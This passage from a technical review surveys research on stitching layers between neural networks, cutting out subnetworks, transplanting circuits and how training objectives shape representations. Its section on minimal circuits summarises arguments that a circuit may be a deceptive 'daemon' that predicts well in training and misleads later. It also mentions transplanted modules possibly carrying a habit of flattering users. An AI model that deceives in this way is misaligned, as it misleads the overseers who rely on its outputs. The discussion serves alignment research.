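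High penalties are also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity consider them good evidence that two representations differ in function, but Smith and colleagues point out that training may have missed a good *s*. In their larger experiments, Smith and colleagues trained each *s* for only 20 passes through the data, without tuning. The failure to stitch Stylized ImageNet into ImageNet may also reflect the source's low accuracy (56%) on its own task.

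Like a probe, a stitching layer can therefore go wrong if all the dirty rooms in its training photographs are kitchens. In that case, *s* can pass the robot's signal for kitchen tiles to the inspector's upper layers as the signal for dirt. The penalty would be zero on similar photographs, but the inspector would fail every clean kitchen.

The penalty can also be low when the source's representation is slanted. Suppose the robot's representation contains the number *a* = *d* + 2*k*, where *d* is the amount of dirt and *k* is 1 in kitchens and 0 elsewhere, and also contains *k* separately. The robot's estimate *a* is too high by 2 in every kitchen. But *s* can learn to compute *a* − 2*k*, which is exactly *d*, as long as the photographs used to train it include both clean and dirty kitchens. The inspector then works perfectly. The low penalty therefore depends on both *r* and *s*. It shows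 that the host can use the source's layers on data like the stitching set, but not that those layers hold the same information as the host's own, or that the source's objective has not affected them.

### Testing what the source cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to repair the method by looking at the differences that a source ignores. Their procedure has four steps:

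1. Take a training image *x* and record the source's representation of it at the cut.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the source gives the new image, *x*′, almost the same representation as *x*.
3. Train *s* on images like *x*′, using the intact host's response to them as the target.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images and measure how closely its answers agree with the intact host's.

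The source responds to *x*′ and *x* in the same way. If the host does too, its responses are sensible targets and the stitched network should work. If the host relies on something that *x*′ lacks, its response to *x*′ is a useless target and the stitched network should fail. The targets have to come from the host, because when the researchers used the true labels instead, the procedure gave much the same results as ordinary stitching.

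They tried four sources with a single CIFAR-10 host: the host itself, a copy trained from different random weights, a self-supervised network, and a network trained on images in which coloured pixels revealed the class. This last network did barely better than chance on ordinary images. Under ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with the host when the cut was deep. Under the new procedure, the coloured-pixel network's agreement with the host fell to chance.

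The self-supervised source also lost agreement faster than the copy with different starting weights. This qualifies the 2021 result, in which self-supervised layers seemed about as good a replacement as layers from another supervised network. The two kinds of layers may be equally useful for the task but discard different information about the image.

In a further experiment, Athanasiadis and colleagues used a source and a host trained without the coloured pixels, and added the pixels only to the images on which they trained *s*. With ordinary stitching, *s* learned to use the pixels. The same happened with direct matching, although it involves no labels. So *s* may pick up any signal in the source's representation that happens to be predictive in the stitching set, even if neither network used it before. This matters for leaving a goal behind because, in the inspector, that signal could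 be the robot's expected reward, which can also mislead a probe. The new procedure greatly reduced the use of the pixels.

The procedure is also a fairly direct test for omission, because it looks for mismatches such as a filthy shelf and a clean one that have the same representation in the robot but that the intact inspector tells apart. However, the artificial images start as noise, so the inspector's makers could not tell from a poor result that shelves were the problem. They also could not tell which network was at fault, since an inspector that reacted to irrelevant wallpaper would disagree with the robot too. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true measure of similarity to check their results against, and that they tested only image classifiers.

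### Linear maps between language models

Stitching language models could help researchers reuse tools from a small model on a large one. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between pairs of models of different sizes. An affine map multiplies a representation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They trained a map in each direction to directly match the other model's representations, and added a penalty if a representation sent there and back did not return to its starting point.

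The table shows how well the stitched models predicted the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better.

| Pair of models | Small, intact | Large, intact | Small model's layers into large | Large model's layers into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
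| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the intact models. That is reasonable for GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium, which did almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small alone, but it overstates how well the small Gemma model did when stitched into the large one. A penalty of 0.92 means the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5.

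The maps were better at transferring individual tools such as probes. The researchers trained probes on the smaller Pythia model for eight yes-or-no classification tasks. They then mapped the larger model's representations into the smaller model's space and applied the probes there. Without retraining, the probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on the larger model.

They also transferred *steering vectors*, directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its representations. Some vectors made the Gemma models answer English prompts in another language. A transferred vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own vector for some languages but hardly at all for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

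The same kind of affine map transferred both probes, which read information, and steering vectors, which change what a model does. Such a map therefore can't be relied on to transfer knowledge without behaviour. But the evidence covers only simple habits, such as the choice of language, and researchers had to add the steering vectors deliberately, so it does not show that a preference would transfer on its own.

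To see what transfers badly, Chen and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a representation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change the topic but keep the structure. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a feature as structural if it was active in every version and as semantic if it wasn't. A feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, while a feature for food would be semantic.

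Chen and colleagues then measured how similarly each feature affected predictions in the two GPT-2 models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra capacity for more specific concepts. If so, transfer is hardest to predict for knowledge of particular subjects, which is probably what people would most want to extract.

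A feature can also gain a new role when it is transferred to another model. One feature in GPT-2 small partly switched off an attention head, a component that moves information between words. In GPT-2 medium, the transferred feature did the same to one head but also helped to switch attention on, and the researchers could not explain why.

All these pairs came from the same family and had the same kind of training data and objective. The results are therefore evidence about maps between models of different sizes, but they don't show how well a map would work between models trained for different purposes.

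Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues tested maps between models from different families in *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026). They first replaced the vectors that represent individual tokens at Gemma 3's input with those from Qwen3, another language model, for the 82,663 tokens the two models share. Before swapping the vectors in, they applied a linear map to Qwen3's vectors and adjusted for length. The shared tokens made up at least 79% of the text in the tests. Gemma 3 then answered 77.5% of questions correctly on a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 78.7% before the change and about 50% with a random map.

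A map restricted to rotation did much worse, at 53.9%, even though it placed 97.6% of held-out tokens nearest to the right counterpart. In the experiments with coloured digits, by contrast, a stitched network worked well although its halves used different information. How well a stitched network performs and how closely its halves match therefore have to be measured separately.

A single linear layer can also connect a model of speech to a model of text. Kielian and colleagues trained one, which they call an adapter, to connect the sound-processing part of the speech recogniser Whisper to a frozen Gemma 3. The combination got 3.0% of words wrong on clear recordings, compared with 4.1% for Whisper alone. This shows that a linear connection is enough, but not that the combination is a better recogniser, because the adapter had trained on that collection of recordings and Whisper had not.

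Finally, they chained two connections together. They trained a speech adapter for the older Gemma 2 and then used a linear bridge to carry its output into Gemma 3. The results depended almost entirely on which vectors they had used to fit the bridge:

| How they fitted the bridge | Words wrong with the Whisper adapter (%) | Words wrong with the adapter for Moonshine, another speech model (%) |
|---|---|---|
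| On the Whisper adapter's output | 3.2 | 75.4 |
| On the Moonshine adapter's output | 67.4 | 4.3 |
| On both | 3.1 | 4.3 |

Bridges fitted only on text or token vectors never worked. Across 113 set-ups and 628,167 transcripts, every set-up had an error rate of at least 50%. Small changes to the source also raised errors. When the researchers replaced the Whisper adapter with one that differed mainly in its training algorithm, but kept the old bridge, the error rate rose from 3.2% to 40.5%. About half of that came from recordings for which Gemma 3 wrote nothing.

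The bridge fitted on both adapters shows that a linear map can handle both kinds of input, so the failures came from what the fitting data left out. Speech vectors point in directions in which token vectors have almost no component. If every vector in the fitting data has the form (*a*, 0), the data can't determine what the map should do with (0, *b*), however many examples there are. Kielian and colleagues warn that the success of the other bridges does not by itself show that the two language models have related representations, because they trained those bridges on the same recordings and with the same loss as a direct adapter.

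A stitching layer can therefore also cause omissions. If the company trains *s* only on photographs of floors, the inspector may miss dirt on shelves even though the robot's layers represent it. As with a probe, the company should first retrain *s* with some photographs of shelves, and suspect the robot's objective only if the inspector still misses the dirt.

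## Cutting out a subnetwork and running it elsewhere

Stitching moves whole layers, so it also moves whatever else they compute. Someone who wants only the dirt detector could instead cut out the smallest piece of the robot's network that still detects dirt and run it in the inspector. If the piece is small enough, it might not have the capacity to represent the robot's goal.

### Whether the smallest circuit can have aims

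Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, considered this hope in its most favourable case. He asked whether the minimal circuit for a task can be a "daemon", a program that has aims of its own and solves the task only because doing so serves those aims. He was worried that a daemon would predict well while that served its aims, but might give misleading predictions once conditions changed. A circuit here is a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of logic gates that turns input bits into output bits, and the minimal circuit for a task is the one that solves it with the fewest gates.

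Intuitively, the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a daemon. Suppose a dirt detector has 1,000,000 gates, and 50,000 of them work out whether reporting dirt honestly serves the detector's aims. If the answer is always yes in testing, an engineer could replace those gates with a constant "yes". The smaller circuit would do equally well in testing and could never decide to lie, so the original wasn't minimal. Christiano also argues that the part of the daemon that solves the problem is itself a smaller circuit.

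Even if this is right, it only shows that the smaller circuit exists. The daemon's computations may be so tangled, in the extreme case by cryptographic obfuscation, that no efficient procedure can produce the smaller circuit from them. A robot could therefore contain a clean detector that nobody can extract.

The argument also doesn't cover every kind of aim. In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai imagined a minimal circuit that is as good as humans at leaving descendants. It would probably pursue things like tasty food directly, because that takes less computation, and would keep pursuing them even if they no longer led to descendants. Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of daemon. A *downstream* daemon performs well because good performance leads to something it aims for, such as its own survival. An *upstream* daemon aims for something that leads to good performance, such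 as tasty food. The pruning argument is plausible only for downstream daemons.

Most of the learned goals described earlier look more like the upstream kind. The CoinRun agent learned to run right because that was how it got the coin, not because it had worked out that running right would serve some further purpose. A circuit for "go right" probably needs fewer gates than one for "find the coin", so pruning might even favour it.

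Another commenter proposed a counterexample in which the task involves an agent. Suppose we train a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The circuit has to contain something like the opponent. If the opponent knows that the later games will be different, it can use the early ones to teach us a strategy that it will exploit later. The minimal circuit reproduces this plan, so it predicts well in training and then misleads us. One reply raised in the discussion is to restrict the claim to "generic" problems that have no agent built into them. This would exclude predicting what a restaurant owner will tell an inspector, but presumably not detecting dirt.

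*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that more natural tasks can also cause problems, because a minimal circuit may itself do machine learning. For example, a circuit might have to do many tasks of the form "classify this image according to these labelled examples". It could store a solution for each task or contain a general learning algorithm. If each stored solution takes 1,000 gates and the learning algorithm takes 1,000,000, learning needs fewer gates once there are more than 1,000 tasks. The minimal circuit would then search for a model that fits the examples and run whatever it finds.

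Suppose that on one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive model. Hubinger combines all the tasks into one, which starts in a randomly chosen task and stays there. The expected reward in the combined task is the average over the separate tasks, so the circuit that is minimal for the separate tasks is also minimal for the combined one, and it behaves deceptively on part of it. Minimizing the outer circuit puts no pressure on the inner model to be small, so the argument about wasted gates doesn't apply to the inner model.

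The argument depends mostly on the assumption that learning is sometimes the smallest solution. One commenter noticed that the proof would work with any other property in place of deceptiveness. Another doubted the assumption, because people resort to learning when they don't know enough to write down good rules, whereas the smallest circuit could just contain the rules. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to see what could beat a search that keeps stepping downhill.

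Christiano found the argument reasonably convincing and narrowed the question to whether the search for small circuits can ever cause the deception, or whether the cause is always something else, such as an unsafe search inside the circuit. If it is always something else, penalising computation might still help, as long as the inner search faces the same penalty. Christiano considers it unclear whether anyone could arrange that.

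Nobody can find the minimal circuit for detecting dirt in photographs, and Christiano concedes that nearly all realistic training favours simple solutions rather than ones with few gates. But the argument does help to show that cutting could remove reasoning the task doesn't need. The slant would remain if the engineers chose the piece by how well it reproduces the robot's own readings. If those readings are 2 points too high in every kitchen, the smallest circuit that reproduces them will have the same error. To avoid this, the engineers would have to compare the piece's readings with the real amount of dirt.

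### Finding a piece that does one job

Real networks might not contain separate pieces to cut out. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tested this with tasks that combine two simpler rules. In one task, a network sees four images, each containing two shapes, and has to pick the odd one out. In the other three, one shape is inside the other *and* touches it. The network could have separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", which the paper calls *structural compositionality*, or it could match each image to a stored template of the combination.

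They proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network on the full task. The networks in the main analysis were over 99% accurate.
2. Freeze its weights and learn a *mask*, which keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. The mask's training examples depend only on "inside", and a penalty on the number of kept weights keeps the subnetwork small.
3. Test the subnetwork on cases where the odd image breaks only the "inside" rule, and on cases where it breaks only the "touching" rule.
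4. Go back to the full network, delete the subnetwork and run the same two tests on what is left.

If the network has separate detectors, the subnetwork should do well on "inside" and badly on "touching", and the remainder should do the reverse. If the network learned only the combination, the subnetwork and the remainder should each do about equally well on both. The deletion test matters because a subnetwork that does one job might also contain weights that the other job uses.

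The researchers used three pairs of visual rules, built from "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes, and several grammatical tasks for a small version of BERT. The results mostly suggested separate detectors, some very clearly, but others were mixed. In an image network trained on number and touching, "touching" seemed to occupy a small separate subnetwork, while "number" was spread more widely.

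Choosing which of a network's weights to keep is a kind of training, so a mask can create a detector that the network didn't already have, much as a strong probe can. Lepori and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on networks with random weights. All the language results differed significantly from those for random networks, but three of the six visual results for ResNet-50 did not. Pretraining BERT on general text made separate subnetworks more consistent, but pretraining the image networks had no clear benefit.

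Ordinary training sometimes produces separable pieces without being designed to, which is encouraging for the inspector's makers. However, both pieces in these experiments are detectors, and nobody tried to separate a detector from whatever makes an agent act on what it detects. Researchers could use the same procedure to try this. They would learn a mask for the amount of dirt, check that the resulting subnetwork *can't* predict the robot's reward when the reward no longer tracks the amount of dirt, then delete the subnetwork and see whether the rest of the network can still predict it. They would also have to name the pieces in advance, so the method wouldn't reveal a third computation that nobody thought to look for.

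### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, they propose that conventional training tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, so that changing a person's hair colour in an image generator also changes the trees behind them. Their ideal is a *unified factored representation*, with one mechanism for each concept and no interference.

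Their main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. A network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole image. Every unit also has a value at every position, so researchers can display each unit as a picture and see how the network builds up its output.

One such network outputs an image of a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose which to breed from. Nobody had set out to get a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into ordinary layers. They then trained a second network, with the same layout but random initial weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard training method. The two networks' images look identical.

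The networks are very different inside. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained one, the two sides don't become symmetric until the output layer, and earlier layers contain a patchwork of unrelated patterns. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing any weight in the trained network just distorts the picture.

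Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network has neat components that don't line up with individual units or weights. They displayed combinations of units and moved many weights at once in random directions, and the disorder remained. Gradient descent may not be the cause of the disorder. In an earlier study, Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had a finished picture as its target. The skull's ancestors, by contrast, were symmetric before they looked like anything, and later versions inherited the symmetry.

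We don't yet know whether large models are like this. A network trained on only one picture gains little from learning that skulls are symmetric, and Kumar and colleagues wonder whether training on trillions of skulls would produce a unified representation. Their evidence about large models is mostly indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong all three times. An image generator from 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Such failures suggest separate mechanisms, but a shared mechanism would fail in the same way if it received worse input about geese. GPT-4 no longer made the arithmetic mistake, which could mean that its mechanisms had merged or just that it had more of them.

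Studies of models' internals provide somewhat better support. Researchers found that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules, each for particular squares, rather than the general rules of the game. Kumar and colleagues conclude only that large models may well have this problem.

The results on masks contradict them less than it might seem. A mask can select weights from anywhere in the network, so what looks like one subnetwork can be five separate fragments of a dirt detector. Lepori and colleagues showed that some jobs are separable, but not that each has a single mechanism. If the robot detects dirt one way in kitchens and another way in attics, and the engineers learn their mask from photographs of kitchens, they will probably keep only the kitchen mechanism. The inspector would then miss dirt in attics that the robot could see. As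 with stitching, this omission would come from the engineers' choice of photographs, not from the robot's objective.

### Tests of published circuits

Researchers had already described circuits in language models in detail, and Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested how well six of them fit the idea of a self-contained part. Engineers had built two of the six by hand, by compiling short programs into network weights. Researchers had found the other four in trained models:

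- The *induction* circuit continues a repeated sequence. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it predicts "ley".
- The *indirect object* circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- The *greater-than* circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.
- The *docstring* circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a computer program.

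An ideal circuit passes three strict tests. *Equivalence* requires the circuit to outperform the whole model about as often as the whole model outperforms it. *Independence* requires that, after the circuit is removed, the scores of the remaining network have no statistical relationship to the whole model's scores. *Minimality* requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than an irrelevant connection added at random.

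The two hand-built circuits behaved as ideal circuits should. Of the two circuits from toy models, the induction circuit passed the tests of independence and minimality but failed equivalence, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The greater-than and indirect object circuits, which came from the more realistic GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. The researchers could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit without making either a worse match for the model.

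The tests are very strict, and the four circuits were still far from arbitrary. The indirect object and greater-than circuits matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

When researchers "remove" a connection, the part that loses its input still has to receive something. In most of these experiments, it received the signal that the model produces for a similar sentence with the key word changed, such as one with 1901 in place of 1973. The circuit therefore never ran by itself, because the rest of the model still supplied realistic background signals. With this method, removing the greater-than or indirect object circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model, but this stopped happening when Shi and colleagues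 replaced the missing signals with zeros. A host would supply different background signals from either of these, so a circuit that works with both replacements may not work there.

These tests also measure only agreement with the *model*, so a slanted circuit could get an excellent score.

### Moving attention heads to another network

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether part of a network works elsewhere by moving an induction circuit from one network to another. The donor was a language model with 127 million parameters that they had trained on 100 million words of English. The host had the same architecture but random weights.

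The circuit relies on two kinds of attention head. Suppose the text so far is "a b c a b". A *previous-token head* has recorded at "c" that "b" came before it. At the second "b", an *induction head* finds the position with that record and copies its token, "c", to the output. This process doesn't depend on what a, b or c means.

Fittschen and colleagues copied various parts of the donor into the host, trained the resulting network on another 30 million words, and measured how well it predicted text. They also did the reverse, giving only those parts of the donor new random weights. The table gives each network's advantage over one that started entirely from random weights, as a percentage of the full donor's advantage.

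| Parts | Copied into a random network (%) | Randomised in the donor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 only | 14 | 30 |
| Six circuit heads | 15 | 59 |
| Six random heads | −12 | 97 |
| Layer 0 and six random heads | 37 | 28 |
| Layer 0 and six circuit heads | 79 | 6 |

Layer 0 and the six heads recover 14% and 15% separately but 79% together. This is because a previous-token head, which has to find the position just before the current one whatever word is there, uses a fixed signal that part of layer 0 adds at every position. The head stopped working when the researchers set that part's output to zero in the donor, but it worked perfectly when they replaced the output with its average, which contains no information about the text. A dirt detector could similarly depend on a constant that another part of the robot supplies, and fail in the inspector even though no information about dirt is missing.

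About half of the 79% came from copying layer 0 and any six heads from the same layers. Without the random-head control, one might credit the induction circuit with the whole 79%. Beyond what layer 0 contributed, the circuit heads added 65 points and the random heads added 23.

Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand in a random network, using statistics measured on the donor but copying none of its weights. After the same training, this network's perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a network with no donor. So the benefit came from what the circuit does, not from knowledge of English hidden in the weights. This is very strong evidence that a computation can work without the network it came from, but the circuit is exceptionally simple, and the researchers understood it well enough to write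 down every step.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a transplanted circuit works as is, because all the networks were trained further after the transplant. The circuit helped the host early on, but the host would eventually have caught up without it. Natural-language donors reduced perplexity by up to 45% after 10 million words of further training, but only by about 1% after 300 million. The researchers also measured only perplexity.

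In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) moved a single attention head and did no training afterwards, using the sentences about Mary and John. For a period early in training, Pythia language models usually rank the wrong name, the one that appears twice, above the right one. At its worst, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name higher only 31.7% of the time. Later in training, one attention head learns to lower the repeated name's score. Dahiya and Blondin copied that head's final weights into the same position in the early model and left everything else unchanged.

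| Model size (parameters) | Preference for the correct name, early model | After the transplant | Share of the gap to the final model closed (%) | Accuracy after the transplant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.753 | 0.849 | 35.3 | 68.7 |
| 410 million | −0.702 | 1.876 | 67.9 | 89.3 |
| 1 billion | −0.543 | 0.984 | 40.5 | 81.0 |

The preference is the score (logit) that the model gives the correct name minus the score it gives the wrong one, so a negative number means the wrong name scored higher.

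The transplanted head worked in another model, but the conditions were very favourable. The host model was an earlier version of the source model, so the two probably stored much of their information in similar places. The host also already had heads that copied the repeated name to the output, which gave the new head something to suppress.

Another of Dahiya and Blondin's experiments shows how much a signal's effect depends on the parts that receive it. They disrupted the 160-million-parameter model's internal state at the second "John", where the repetition becomes apparent. This raised the preference for the correct name by about 0.9 in the early model but lowered it by about 4.1 in the final model. Information from that position was harmful until the model had parts that could use it properly. Even an accurate dirt signal could therefore make an inspector worse if its upper layers had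 learned to respond to a different kind of signal.

### Copying modules between finished models

In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried transplanting modules, or blocks of weights, between language models that had both finished training. One pair was Phi-3-mini and its successor, Phi-3.5-mini. The other was the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and a version of it trained further to follow instructions. The researchers ran both models in each pair on mathematics problems and ranked the matching modules by how much their activity differed between the two models. They then copied the top-ranked modules from the better model into the worse one, without further training.

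The researchers report that transplants raised accuracy to as much as 2.33 times its original level, and in one case closed 300% of the gap between the models. But the test had only 50 questions. The 2.33-fold improvement was from 3 correct answers to 7, while the source model got 15. In the 300% case, the weaker model went from 3 correct answers to 6, while the stronger one got 4. In each setting, the researchers also tried five different numbers of modules and reported the one that scored best on those same questions. Luck could account for a good part of such small gains.

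Yoon and colleagues controlled for some things by using the same prompt throughout, turning off random sampling and doing no training after the transplant. They did not copy randomly chosen modules for comparison, so the results can't show that the selected modules had anything special to do with mathematics. That comparison matters because, in the induction experiment, random heads plus layer 0 achieved almost half as much as the real circuit.

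Even if the gains are real, they may not reflect better mathematical ability. The prompt asked for a final answer in a box, and the scoring checked for one, so a model that had only become better at following the prompt, or at finishing within the length limit, would have scored higher. The researchers say the two Gemma models differ in things like answer format, length and when to stop, and they think this explains why the procedure mostly selected attention modules for that pair. The transplant may therefore have moved the source model's trained habits as well as its mathematical skill, or instead of it.

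The paper says that the host kept most of its existing abilities, but it reports measuring only accuracy on the mathematics questions. That measurement would not show whether the copied modules had also made the host more inclined to flatter its users. The before-and-after test for carried preference could show this, with random modules as a control. The best source models for such a test are ones with a known bad habit, like those used in the transplants from misaligned models described below.

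## How the training objective shapes what a network represents

The cleaning robot has a dirt detector because training rewarded it for collecting dirt. A company choosing where to get a detector needs to know how much a network's features, the quantities its layers compute, depend on the objective. The direct test is to train networks that differ only in their objective and compare their features. This is difficult because changing the objective often changes the training data too.

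### Nine ways to train the same classifier

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, kept the data and the architecture fixed. They trained ResNet-50 networks to label the photographs in ImageNet, with nine different loss functions and eight networks for each. The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label:

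*L* = −*z*_c + log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

Here *z*ₖ is the network's score for label *k*, and *c* is the correct label. The alternatives include adding a penalty for large scores, using only the angle between vectors (cosine softmax), and minimising the squared error of the scores.

Every alternative except squared error significantly improved accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers then froze the networks and used eight other collections of photographs to train linear classifiers on the features just below the output. They also retrained all the layers on each collection. The table shows four of the losses.

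| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Dishes, frozen features (%) | Car models, frozen features (%) | Car models, all layers retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

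The standard loss had the lowest ImageNet accuracy and, on most of the other collections, the most useful frozen features. Class separation accounts for much of this. It compares the average distance between two photographs of the same class with the average distance between any two photographs, both measured in the network's representation:

*R*² = 1 − *d*_within / *d*_total

If the representations of two sports car photographs are typically 0.1 apart and those of any two photographs 0.5 apart, the separation is 0.8. A network with high separation gives all sports cars nearly the same representation. That is enough to label them "sports car", but it preserves little information about which model each one is.

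A network's accuracy on its own task doesn't measure how useful its representations are for other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues varied a setting of the cosine loss called the temperature. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but cut accuracy at identifying car models from 45.1% to 25.7%.

The features omit this information, at least for a host that can only read them linearly, and the omission seems to happen late in the network. The networks were much alike until about the last third of their layers, as measured by CKA, the similarity score used in the stitching experiments. Retraining all the layers removed almost all of the difference between losses, but it could have taught the networks some details they had not kept. The similarity of the earlier layers is therefore better evidence that they still held the information.

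High separation can help if the host must distinguish the same categories as the source. On a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which were also ImageNet classes, features with slightly more separation than the standard loss produces did slightly better.

All nine losses rewarded the same correct labels, so the experiment varied only how training scored the answers. Changing the task may affect earlier layers than changing the loss does. In the stitching experiments, a network trained only to tell animals from objects supplied less useful representations from about its middle layer onward.

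### Surveys of finished networks

Other researchers compare existing networks, which lets them cover many more objectives but gives them less control. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured the CKA between every pair of 64 vision networks on each of 23 datasets. They then tested whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. For example, if network A is more similar to network B than to network C on photographs of flowers, the same may or may not be true on images of tissue.

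The similarity between two networks' representations is mostly consistent across datasets, with an average correlation of 0.76 between datasets. The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or size did. Consistency was highest among self-supervised networks and lowest between networks trained on labels and networks trained to match images with text. A comparison of networks on kitchen photographs is therefore more likely to hold for attics if the networks are self-supervised. But consistently similar networks aren't necessarily useful, since both can fail to represent dirt.

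The survey also can't fully separate the effects of the objective from those of the data. All the networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, used labels, and only image-text networks were trained on the largest datasets. Ciernik and colleagues also note that the layer they read from self-supervised networks may have been further from the output than the layers they read from the others. If so, part of the apparent effect of the objective would be due to depth.

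*MOSAIC* (2026), a study of networks for examining tissue samples, reports that sharing an objective made representations more alike than sharing an architecture did. The study has a similar problem, however, because in one of its two data collections the only network trained on labels was also the only purely convolutional one.

In a larger survey, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that none of objective, architecture or data explains by itself which networks have widely shared dimensions. They broke down the representations of 162 networks into 50 dimensions each, such as one with high values for animals, and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other networks. A score near 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

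One of the survey's own comparisons qualifies that conclusion. It is close to the ideal experiment, because it used 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different task. The kind of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores. Networks trained to recognise objects and scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and the network trained to remove noise from images had the least. All 25 scored low, with averages of 0.05 to 0.12 for the different kinds of task, against a median of 0.22 for the whole survey. Some of the comparisons that found no effect were also very small. One compared two kinds of objective using ten self-supervised networks. The difference was large, at 1.76 standard deviations, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

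The shared dimensions are attractive for reuse because a feature that appears under many different objectives probably doesn't depend on any one of them. They were also easier to interpret. Human raters found no clear meaning in only 4% of the most shared dimensions, compared with 78% of the least shared. However, the dimensions peculiar to one network contributed just as much to its representation as the shared ones, so a host that receives a whole layer gets a substantial amount of both.

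### Features that an objective has no use for

Measuring directly what a network omits is easier when the experimenter knows in advance which features the input contains and which ones the objective needs. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built an artificial environment where the experimenter controls both. Each image is 12 by 12 pixels. A patch in one corner takes one of two values, and the rest is a moving pattern that a network can learn to predict.

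The patch could be *controllable*, changing with the agent's action, or change at random. It could also be *relevant*, meaning that the agent earned reward for choosing the action that matched it, or have no effect on reward. Pendharkar trained the same network design with several objectives and used a linear probe to read the patch, with these results:

| Objective | Controllable, relevant (%) | Controllable, irrelevant (%) | Random, irrelevant (%) | Random, relevant (%) |
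|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Predict the next representation | 51 | 51 | 52 | 52 |
| Predict it, given the action | 51 | 51 | 52 | 52 |
| Predict it and the reward | 100 | 51 | 52 | 100 |

Guessing would score 50%. The network trained with reward kept information about the patch exactly when reward depended on it. The cleaning robot is expected to make the same kind of omission, registering dirt on the floor but ignoring dirt on a shelf.

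The second row is more surprising, since that objective involves no reward. It trains a network to predict its own representation of the next image instead of the pixels, an approach some researchers favour for world models. Leaving out unpredictable information makes this prediction easier, even if that information matters for another purpose. When Pendharkar widened the representation from 16 numbers to 1,024, the probe's accuracy on the random, relevant patch rose only from 51% to 56%. Adding reward labels to 5% of the training steps raised it to 100%.

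Pendharkar attributes the loss to unpredictability. In a second environment, the same objective preserved a patch that never changed, which supports this explanation. But unpredictability can't be the whole explanation, because the network that received the agent's action also lost a patch that flips with that action. Such a patch is predictable from its current value and the action.

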